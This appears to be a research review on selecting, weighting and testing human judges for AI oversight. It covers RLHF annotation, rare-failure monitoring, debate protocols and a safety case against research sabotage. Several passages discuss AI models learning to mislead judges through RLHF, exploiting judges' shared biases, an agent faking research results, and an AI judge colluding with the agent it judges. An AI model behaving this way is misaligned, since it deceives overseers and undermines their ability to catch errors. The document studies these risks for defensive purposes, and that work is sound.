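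Questions with obvious answers mostly measure attention. In one of Liu and colleagues' models, a judge pays attention to a share θ of items and guesses on the rest, so accuracy on obvious items is θ + (1 − θ)/2. A score of 80% would mean that the judge attended to only 60% of them. Even a perfect score is little evidence that the judge could find a subtle bug. If a reward model is used to choose the gold questions and it overrates long answers, the questions may reward judges for overrating them too.

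### Estimating accuracy without known answers

Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates judges' accuracy and the correct answers together, using only the votes. Suppose that five judges answer yes or no to six items:

| Item | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
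| 4 | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 6 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A simplified version, which gives each judge a single accuracy and treats yes and no as equally likely beforehand, works as follows:

1. Take the majority verdicts as provisional answers.
2. Score the judges against them. A, B and D are right on five of six items, and C and E on four.
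3. Turn the scores into odds, which are 5 to 1 for A, B and D and 2 to 1 for C and E, and use them to recalculate each answer. On item 6, the votes for no count 5 × 5 = 25 and those for yes 2 × 5 × 2 = 20, so the probability of no is 25/45, or 56%. The other five majority verdicts stand, each with a probability of at least 95%.
4. Score the judges again, counting each verdict by the probability that it is right. A and B rise to 91%, D falls to 74%, and C and E fall to 57%.
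5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle. In the next round, the probability of no on item 6 is already 95%.

The method has overturned a three-to-two majority because the two dissenters had better records. The full version also estimates how common each answer is and gives each judge separate error rates for items whose true answer is yes and items whose true answer is no. Separate rates matter in monitoring, where one judge may miss many dangerous actions and another may flag many harmless ones.

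Six items are far too few in practice. Further rounds push the estimated accuracy of A and B towards 100% only because they never disagreed with each other. They might both be excellent, or they might have attended the same misleading training session or consulted the same AI assistant. We can't tell which from the votes alone.

Agreement is an even worse guide on items that mislead most people. Suppose typical judges are right on 35% of such items and one exceptional judge is right on 90%. Two typical judges agree with each other 54.5% of the time, but the exceptional judge agrees with each of them only 38% of the time. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models a group whose members estimate an expert's competence from how often they expect to agree with that expert. On these items, such a group would give the best judge the lowest weight. A few gold questions of this kind would reveal the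 mistake.

### Weighting by stated confidence

A judge may also know some items better than others, which their average accuracy doesn't show. If judges state their confidence in each verdict, the developer can weight each vote separately. AISI treats two uses of confidence as open questions for alignment. One is to give less weight to a judge's less confident choices, and the other is to give less weight to judges whose confidence is poorly calibrated.

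Poor calibration can give a judge far too much weight. A judge who claims 95% confidence but is right only 70% of the time would receive a weight of 2.94 instead of 0.85. That is enough to outvote three equally accurate judges who report their confidence correctly. Gold questions can also reveal poor calibration by showing how often each judge is right at each level of confidence.

### Evidence that selection works

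In *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), Mannes, Soll and Larrick ranked people by a sign of ability, such as accuracy on a few recent questions, and averaged the estimates of the top five. In simulations and 90 existing datasets, this average was accurate across a wide range of conditions, whereas averaging everyone's estimates and following one expert each did badly in some conditions. A group of five can leave out the weak judges while limiting the harm from a mistake in the ranking.

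The strategy needs several good judges to choose from. In the example with one judge at 90% accuracy and four at 60%, the top five would be the whole panel. Mannes and colleagues studied numerical estimates, where errors in opposite directions cancel. Errors cancel differently when judges vote on two answers.

The geopolitical forecasting tournaments that inspired Irving and Askell tested selection, training and teamwork. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) reports that all three improved accuracy over two years. The researchers placed the top 2% of first-year forecasters in elite teams. They let other forecasters share information and discuss their reasons in ordinary teams, and taught some of them to look up how often similar events had happened. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) found that less than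 an hour of training improved accuracy scores by 6 to 11% over four years of tournaments.

Judges of AI outputs are harder to rank than forecasters, because few of their verdicts are ever proved right or wrong. General measures of ability may not identify the best judges either, since Recchia and colleagues found only a weak link between judges' numeracy and their accuracy.

### How AI developers screen judges

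Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors as judges for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They chose people who agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, aiming for roughly 75% agreement on both. They also graded answers that candidates wrote to sensitive requests. The judges they hired agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, while a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed on about 77%. Screening judges for agreement with the researchers therefore did not visibly increase their agreement with one another, although the groups may have differed in other ways.

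In the same year, Anthropic took another approach, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes. Bai and colleagues let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. They removed only a few people whose work was very poor, and hoped that varied data would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked set. OpenAI's test suits a developer who wants judges to apply the developer's own standard repeatedly, while Anthropic's approach makes more sense if judges might notice something the developer has missed.

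Developers have since turned to specialists for harder tasks. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset with more than 40,000 samples, used separate pools of specialist judges for different kinds of task and for different languages. Reward models trained on it achieved leading results on two public benchmarks, but it is unclear how much the specialists contributed, because the tasks were also harder and more varied than those in earlier datasets.

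Lambert notes that industrial RLHF is closed, so outsiders have few ways to check whether a model behaves as the instructions to its judges intended, or whether paid judges follow those instructions rather than their own values. Liu and colleagues say that quality control relies on an honour code or on laborious checks by experts.

### Experts and crowd workers

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) claims that reward models already outperform non-expert judges in many cases, so only the best human judgements can improve them further. If this is right, adding more non-expert judges would often waste money.

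*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared how three communication experts, a crowd of online workers and several AI judges rated supportive messages in 200 conversations. It measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The median kappa across 21 rating questions was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between the experts and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The crowd workers were less reliable than the AI under all four rating schemes.

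The experts agreed closely about visible behaviour, such as whether a message gave practical advice (0.77), but much less about whether it interpreted the other person's feelings (0.29). Where the experts agreed more with each other, Gemini's ratings usually agreed more with theirs too (correlation 0.67). For crowd workers, the correlation was only 0.17, so they often disagreed with the experts even on questions where the experts agreed with each other.

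The figure of 0.60 does not mean that Gemini was a better judge than the experts, because Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini's ratings with the median of three expert ratings, which contains less random error than any single rating. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from AI models, AI judges agreed with the average of two experts at 0.63 to 0.72, and the paper warns against misreading this result in the same way. Kumar and colleagues' study also does not show how well crowd workers judge fluent AI text, because people wrote all the messages in it.

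In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated AI answers to patients' questions, and the two groups seemed to want different things. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. But laypeople placed more trust in the Gemini answers that physicians rated as more accurate. With so few raters, either pattern could be due to chance, but the first suggests how training on lay ratings could make medical answers simpler and less complete.

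Experts can also disagree in consistent ways. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), mental health experts rated AI answers on a five-point scale. One expert gave an average of 3.8 for whether answers set proper boundaries and included ethical disclaimers, while another gave 2.1. The stricter expert paid particular attention to cultural context and engagement with the patient. Hiring more people like either expert would make the average more precise, but it would reflect only that expert's clinical outlook.

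### Attitudes to AI

A judge's opinion of AI may affect how well they check its work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each worker checked ten tables. The first three were either all correct or all incorrect, to test whether first impressions mattered. The researchers scored the remaining seven, four of which contained an error.

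A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had completed a survey of their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes left more of the AI's errors uncorrected. Sceptics changed more of the correct figures but were more accurate overall. The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Workers who had not taken the survey, more than half of the total, performed much like the AI enthusiasts. The quality of the AI's suggestions in the first three tables made no clear difference, so a short run of good or bad suggestions apparently does not change how people check the rest.

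Researchers cannot assign attitudes at random, so something that accompanies scepticism, such as knowledge of how AI fails, may explain the result. The AI in this experiment was also wrong more than half the time. Scepticism could lower overall accuracy when the AI is mostly reliable, as hearing an opponent can in a debate. A developer looking for rare, serious mistakes might still prefer sceptical judges, since they left fewer errors uncorrected. Beck and colleagues recommend recruiting judges with a range of attitudes, and warn that AI researchers may judge their own systems too favourably.

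### Training, pay and time

Judges in *Bias in the Loop* corrected 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. All had gone through a three-screen tutorial with two worked examples, and the rules were on every page. Time spent on the tutorial had almost no correlation with accuracy. Kumar and colleagues cite research showing that crowd workers tend not to read complicated guidelines, so longer instructions may not help. Practice may work better. In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, judges from a more experienced pool were clearly more accurate, though weaker judges may have dropped out of that pool.

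Evidence on whether pay improves judgements is mixed. Beck and colleagues offered half of the workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the top tenth, and accuracy did not change. However, the bonus was small, and most workers could not expect to win it. Recchia and colleagues' bonus for good questioning had no effect either. Earlier crowd-work studies reviewed in *Bias in the Loop* had conflicting results on performance pay, and higher fixed pay did not consistently improve quality. A bonus might make a careless judge more careful, but it cannot supply knowledge the judge lacks.

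Small differences in effort can bias verdicts. Beck and colleagues required some workers to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's suggestion, while others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to enter a figure rejected fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but also changed fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was no lower. In a task with rare but serious errors, this reluctance would do more harm. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group decide whether a suggestion is wrong and another group correct it.

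More time seems to help a little. Workers who spent longer on the whole task caught more errors and were somewhat more accurate once the researchers controlled for other differences, but they also changed more correct figures. The experiment did not assign people different amounts of time, so careful workers may simply have been slower.

### When failures are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for an object. The volunteers missed it 7% of the time when half of the images contained it, and 30% of the time when only 1% did.

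Experts show the same effect in real work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, but only 12% of the same cancers in a separate session where half of the cases had cancer.

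A person monitoring an AI agent may be in a similar position. Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, since a judge who approves everything is 99% accurate if 1% of actions are dangerous. Choi and colleagues make the same point about AI judges, and recommend comparing the share of correct answers a judge accepts with the share of wrong answers it accepts. A judge who approves everything accepts 100% of both, so its approvals don't help the developer distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. An ordinary sample of 20 gold questions would be useless too, because it would usually contain no dangerous actions.

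One remedy is to plant known failures among the actions that judges review. If 10 of 1,000 actions are dangerous, adding 100 planted ones raises the share to 10%, but gives judges a tenth more work. The planted failures also help to estimate how many real ones a judge misses. Suppose a judge catches 14 of 20 planted failures and reports 7 real ones. If both kinds are equally hard to spot, there were probably about 10 real failures, and the judge missed about 3. The planted failures have to resemble real ones, or judges will learn to recognise them and relax the rest of the time.

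Planting more dangerous cases makes judges readier to raise an alarm without necessarily making them better at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues attributed the effect to a change in how much evidence people want before they report a target. Several attempts to correct this failed, but short retraining sessions with many targets and immediate feedback worked. After these sessions, people kept to a better standard of evidence even while targets were rare. A developer could give monitors similar sessions between shifts. However, all these experiments used images, and AISI lists how to keep auditors alert when most of what they review is harmless as a research question.

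### Questions without a single right answer

Accuracy, weights and gold questions make sense only if an item has a correct answer, and questions of taste or value often have none.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, collected 10,920 judgements of short literary excerpts. Each reader saw two excerpts in the style of the same famous author, one by a trained writer and one by an AI model, without knowing which was which. The readers were 28 people from leading university writing programmes and 516 others with a college education.

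When the AI models were given only instructions and examples, the published odds ratios imply that readers with writing training preferred the AI excerpt for quality about 27% of the time, and general readers about 57% of the time. The trained readers also agreed with each other more (a kappa of 0.41, against 0.08). This doesn't make them right, because they disliked excerpts that were recognisably AI-written, partly for their clichés, and may have learned to do so from the same teachers. They had also written the human excerpts, though none of them judged their own. The general readers may represent the people who will read the text.

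If a developer pools everyone's votes and trains a model on the result, the AI excerpts win when fewer than about 24% of the votes come from trained readers, and the human excerpts win when the share is larger. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would make the outcome more certain, but it can't show what the proportions should be. The developer has to choose them, for example by counting every vote equally or by giving the two groups equal weight, and that choice determines whose taste counts.

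The reasonable choice depends on why the developer asked people for judgements. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes judges who extend the developers' own standard, judges who provide evidence about some fact, and judges who have the authority to decide. Developers who want their own standard applied can select judges who agree with it, and those who want evidence can select accurate judges. But if the judges are there to speak for the public, the panel should resemble the public, and selecting for agreement or accuracy would defeat the purpose. The developer could also keep the groups' results separate and let users choose between styles.

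Some apparent differences in values are only unstable answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined cases where people had rated the same or very similar items more than once. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rated a request for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harm, and a differently worded request for much the same thing at 0. In the two datasets studied, 20% and 36% of the pairs of ratings compared differed by at least 15 points. People may also be consistent but understand the question differently. For example, one may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting. Clearer instructions would fix that kind of disagreement, but not a real difference in values.

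A developer who removes inconsistent judges may also be choosing a stricter standard of harm. In a dataset where 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, the more consistent people gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Leaving out the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a sign that inconsistency biases the results towards permissiveness. But part of the pattern could come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

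## Errors that all judges share

Gold questions, weighting and training can help a developer find good judges, but some flawed outputs will fool even the best of them. These outputs may be rare when the developer first tests the judges, but training the AI on the judges' scores can make them common, because it favours whatever scores highest.

### How selection makes rare errors common

Suppose that 5% of a model's answers contain a flaw that leads every judge to score them above any correct answer. A developer generates n answers to each request and keeps the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-n sampling. A flawed answer wins whenever the set contains at least one, so

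P(flawed answer wins) = 1 − (1 − f)^n

where f is the share of flawed answers the model produces. With 16 answers to choose from, this is 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%.

| Answers to choose from | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 19% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 56% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 96% | 47% | 6% |
| 256 | over 99.9% | 92% | 23% |

The judges haven't become any worse. A test on ordinary outputs would correctly find that the flaw affects one answer in twenty, yet more than half of the answers the developer keeps would have it. Judges therefore need testing on outputs from both before and after selection or training.

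Adding judges would help if they made this mistake independently. Suppose each judge has a 30% chance of overrating a flawed answer, and a flawed answer is chosen only if most judges overrate it. One judge choosing from 16 answers would then pick a flawed one about 21% of the time, five judges about 12% and 21 judges about 2%. If every judge overrates flawed answers, they would pick one 56% of the time, however many judges there are.

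In RLHF, a flaw can spread even if it doesn't fool everyone. Many versions of RLHF penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. When training reaches the best trade-off between reward and penalty,

new odds of a flawed answer = old odds × e^(reward gap / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If 60% of judges prefer the flawed answer, the reward gap is about 0.4. With β = 0.1, the odds of a flawed answer go from 1 to 19 up to about 55 to 19, so its share rises from 5% to 74%. A stronger penalty would slow the spread of the flaw, but also limit what the model learns from correct judgements.

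### Evidence from training on approval

In 2024, Wen and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on human approval can make a model's answers more convincing without making them correct more often. When they trained on the known correct answers instead, correctness rose while approval rose only slightly or even fell.

Later work has cast doubt on how far the main result applies to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the experiments. In one task, the model answered questions about long stories, but the code cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument only for how plausible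 it sounded.

Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the training experiments with full stories, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy barely rose above chance, although it no longer fell as the reward increased. The missing text therefore seems to explain most of the lost accuracy, but not all of the original pattern.

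They did not repeat the part of the study with human judges and retrained a model for only one of the original settings. They also acknowledge the general risk and say it has already appeared in products trained on user feedback. They report that Wen's team considers the missing information realistic, since people who judge AI outputs often can't check everything either.

The disagreement is partly about which real judges are like those in the experiment. Judges who cannot see the story cannot reward correctness, so training can improve only how convincing the answer sounds. When judges could read the story, correct answers earned more reward. A developer whose judges can check the relevant evidence should expect a result closer to this one, but many oversight tasks have no equivalent of the story for judges to read.

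### Slanted arguments in debate

Debate gives an opponent a reason to expose a misleading argument, but the judge still has to recognise the problem. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this at Brown University with detective stories whose solutions they knew. Two AI debaters accused different suspects, one of whom was guilty. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and picked the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had changed how one side argued, sometimes the correct side and sometimes the incorrect one.

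The changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise win half of the verdicts would win about 59% if its own speeches were changed and 41% if its opponent's were. None of the four types of change had a statistically significant effect on its own. Their estimated effects were similar, at 7 to 11 points, but each estimate used only part of the data.

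A reward model trained on these verdicts, which favoured the altered style 59% to 41%, would give that style about 0.35 more reward, whichever suspect was guilty. This is close to the gap in the RLHF example. But the researchers told the debaters how to argue, so the experiment can't show whether training would lead AI systems to discover the same styles.

The size of the effect is also hard to generalise. Before the experiment, the researchers tried each altered debate on six AI judges. They kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the altered side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. Without this filter, the altered debates might have had less effect on people, so 8.6 points is not an estimate for typical debates. The filter is still somewhat realistic, because training would also select arguments for their effect on a judge.

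The experiment also gave the opponent no chance to respond to anything new. When the researchers altered one side's speeches, they kept the other side's as they were in the original debate. In a live debate, the opponent might have pointed out what was wrong, and judges might have listened.

Only 30% of the participants who saw an altered debate correctly identified which side it favoured. These participants chose that side less often than those who did not identify it (48% against 63%). Noticing the slant may have protected them. However, the researchers asked about it after the verdict, so participants may instead have been more inclined to say that the debate favoured the side they had rejected.

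Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Each story had a fixed speaking order, so this compares two stories with two others, and the second pair may just have been harder. If order does influence verdicts, a developer can deal with it more easily than with most shared errors, by showing each order to half of the judges.

### Letting the challenger overrule the judge

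A developer who can't remove every shared error could look for a procedure that still works when judges make some of them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a form of debate intended to do this.

In the theory of debate, a hard question splits into smaller ones, which split again until each is simple enough for a person to answer. People can't feasibly answer all of these final questions, so the debaters follow one path through the tree to a question they disagree on. The theory usually assumes that the full process of answering every question would give a safe answer, but this can be false if people make systematic errors.

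Irving makes the weaker assumption that judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which. One debater, the proponent, defends a statement, and the other, the challenger, disputes it. The challenger chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions, and can replace the judge's answer to any marked question.

If the statement is false, the challenger can mark the questions the judge gets wrong and correct the answers, so the proponent can't win by exploiting the judge's mistakes. But if the statement is true, the challenger can use the same power to reverse correct answers. The proponent then needs an argument that holds up despite these reversals and the judge's own mistakes.

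Suppose there are 100 possible questions, all equally common, and ε is 2%, so the challenger can overrule two answers. An argument that needs a yes to all 100 questions will lose even if every yes is correct, because the challenger can reverse one. An argument that needs 60 yes answers and has 75 will still succeed, because at least 73 will remain. With debaters of unlimited ability, the proponent wins exactly when there is an argument that can withstand any reversals the challenger is allowed. Irving is less confident about debaters with realistic limits, who could mark only sets of questions that they can describe efficiently.

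A rule that covers every possible question would also be too large to write down. Irving suggests freezing a copy of the challenger before the debate and asking it, one question at a time, whether to overrule the judge. The developer would first check on a random sample that the copy does not overrule the judge too often. The copy would have to know in advance where judges go wrong, which could be very hard.

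### Steering towards judges' mistakes

The assumption that judges are wrong on at most ε of questions depends on which questions the developer counts. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those that trained debaters put to the judge. The two sets could differ greatly, because training might teach debaters to concentrate on strange questions.

For example, judges might be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions, but if half of all debates end on questions from that 1%, they would decide about half of the debates wrongly. A challenger that may overrule judges on 1% of the questions that come up in debates can correct only a small part of these mistakes, while one that may overrule them on 1% of ordinary questions can correct them all. But this larger power might cover nearly every question that matters to a particular debate, and the challenger could also use it to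 defeat true statements.

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai gave an extreme case in which the debate is about whether a particular computer program ever stops running, and ε applies to all possible programs. Only a tiny fraction of those programs are relevant to the debate, so the challenger could rewrite every relevant answer. The proponent would lose unless it could prove its answer without the judge.

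By watching trained debaters, a developer can always find out which questions they raise. The distribution of ordinary questions may be harder to know. In both cases, Irving writes, it is still an assumption that judges are wrong on at most ε of the questions. Further training could also change which questions the debaters raise, so an early measurement might not stay valid.

Dai also objected that nobody can measure ε by experiment for questions without ground truth, which include many of those that developers most want judges to answer. Irving replied that more resources, such as teams of experts with more time, can sometimes produce better answers, and that comparing judges' answers with these would give some idea of ε. He also suggested that developers could raise ε until the AI system stopped making progress on useful tasks, then lower it slightly, though he admitted that this option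 "isn't amazing".

Expert teams can reveal the mistakes that extra time and knowledge correct, but not those they share with ordinary judges. The second option gives a value of ε that fits the developer's budget, but the judges' real error rate could be higher. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought that a useful theory would need to model human error in more detail, since tired people make mostly random mistakes while manipulated people make predictable ones.

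### Rejecting fragile arguments

In a related approach, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets the challenger win by showing that an argument is too sensitive to errors in its supporting claims.

Suppose a statement counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. A proponent says that 66 do. If the statement is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 are false examples. A challenger who picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of finding a false one. If the proponent had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single false one could change the result, and the challenger might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, the challenger can object that the 50-paper argument is too fragile, and the proponent loses.

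Papers may depend on further claims, so the debate can continue through several levels. If the challenger has a one in four chance of choosing a false claim at each of three levels, it reaches a false final claim in one debate out of 64. Repeating the debate about 190 times would give it a 95% chance of reaching at least one. Checking every final claim would take about 970,000 (99³) human judgements.

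However, these guarantees define correctness by human judgement. If the challenger finds a false claim that every judge believes, repeating the debate won't help. The rule against fragile arguments doesn't prevent this. It excludes arguments in which any one of many claims could change the result, because the challenger would have too many to check. It can still allow an argument that rests on a single claim, or on two or three that must all be true, so one mistake that all judges share may decide the debate. Li and colleagues also prove that, for the problems they consider, no procedure that uses only judges' answers can work with substantially fewer of them. Doing better would require some knowledge of how people reach their judgements.

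### What a safety case requires of judges

In a safety case, developers set out their evidence and reasoning for believing that a system won't cause unacceptable harm where they plan to use it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The company would use debate to train the agent to answer honestly, before and during deployment.

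Nobody can check all the agent's answers directly, so the safety case compares them with those of an imaginary process that explores every argument and counterargument and asks a judge every final question. Debate has to give nearly the same answers as this process, and the process has to be right on most questions.

The second condition depends on the quality of human judgement. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out over training, so they focus on systematic ones. Because an AI model that imitates human judges would decide the debates, the safety case needs limits on both how far human judgements can systematically depart from the truth and how far the model's judgements can depart from the human ones.

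Trial debates could provide evidence for the first limit. In mathematics and other fields with known answers, researchers could compare verdicts with the correct answers, but judges might do worse in other fields. Where the answers aren't known, researchers could check whether verdicts look reasonable and whether judges show known biases, though this would miss biases nobody has thought of. It is also unclear how much systematic error is acceptable. The AI model that imitates human judges might also deliberately misrepresent their judgement, perhaps together with the agent it is judging.

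The structure of the debate can also cause shared errors. The safety case relies on a procedure from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. One AI splits a claim into smaller ones, and another estimates how likely each is to be true. Humans judge only in the final round. An AI could use a word in different senses in different parts of its argument. Each part might look right, and every judge would miss the trick because none sees the whole argument.

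The safety case can tolerate a few mistakes because it assumes that useful sabotage takes many harmful actions, too many for an agent with a low error rate. At the end, the company has a version of the agent, trained for checking, debate the research paper several times, and uses the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper had an independent 20% chance of passing each debate, it would pass all five only about once in 3,000 attempts. But if its flaw exploited a bias that all judges share, five debates might be hardly better than one.

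Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts to achieve, and do not think the argument is strong with current techniques. They hope to improve human judgements with better tools, a suitable number and type of judges, and rules that let debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. They also limit the agent to research questions without value judgements, where they expect fewer systematic errors.

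### Reviewing research written by AI

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and three of the researchers behind the safety case examine a broader plan, in which AI agents would do more and more of the research needed to make their successors safe and people would review that research. They argue that this could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no agent were trying to sabotage the work.

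Their first reason is that agents trained on human approval learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't, and that reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which could reveal the test's purpose to the AI system being tested. Some arguments may eventually be too complex for any person to follow, and the amount of AI-written research could leave reviewers less time for each paper.

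A safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper it relies on states its own uncertainty correctly. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that the next AI system is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being misleading. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten mislead would be only about six in a million. But the papers might all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory had a 10% chance of being wrong, and all ten papers would be misleading if it were, the chance that all ten mislead would be at least 10%.

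Bowkis and colleagues expect such connections to be common, because the agents share training data and methods, reviewers share biases, and researchers share assumptions. Some would be easy to see, such as when two papers use the same technique. Others might involve groups of papers that show no connection when compared in pairs. An agent could select a few important papers for people to examine closely, but people would then depend on the agent's judgement about which papers matter.

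Human scientists make shared errors too. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. A vote among experts would probably have supported this view, but new experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity eventually overturned it. Safety researchers may not get the same chance to correct their errors, because a company that trusts a mistaken assessment could release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

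Bowkis and colleagues think that choosing and training judges carefully, improving their tools and organising their discussions would help but would probably not be enough. Splitting the work into easier questions could also help, but some of these would still need difficult judgements, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to the safety of another. Existing methods, including debate, also lack a good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

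Their argument is mostly theoretical, and they do not measure how often reviewers miss errors in AI-written research compared with human work. They suggest several experiments that could measure this. In one, a team would instruct an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would look for them with AI assistance. Because the first team would know where the errors were, the experiment could show which ones get past every kind of review.
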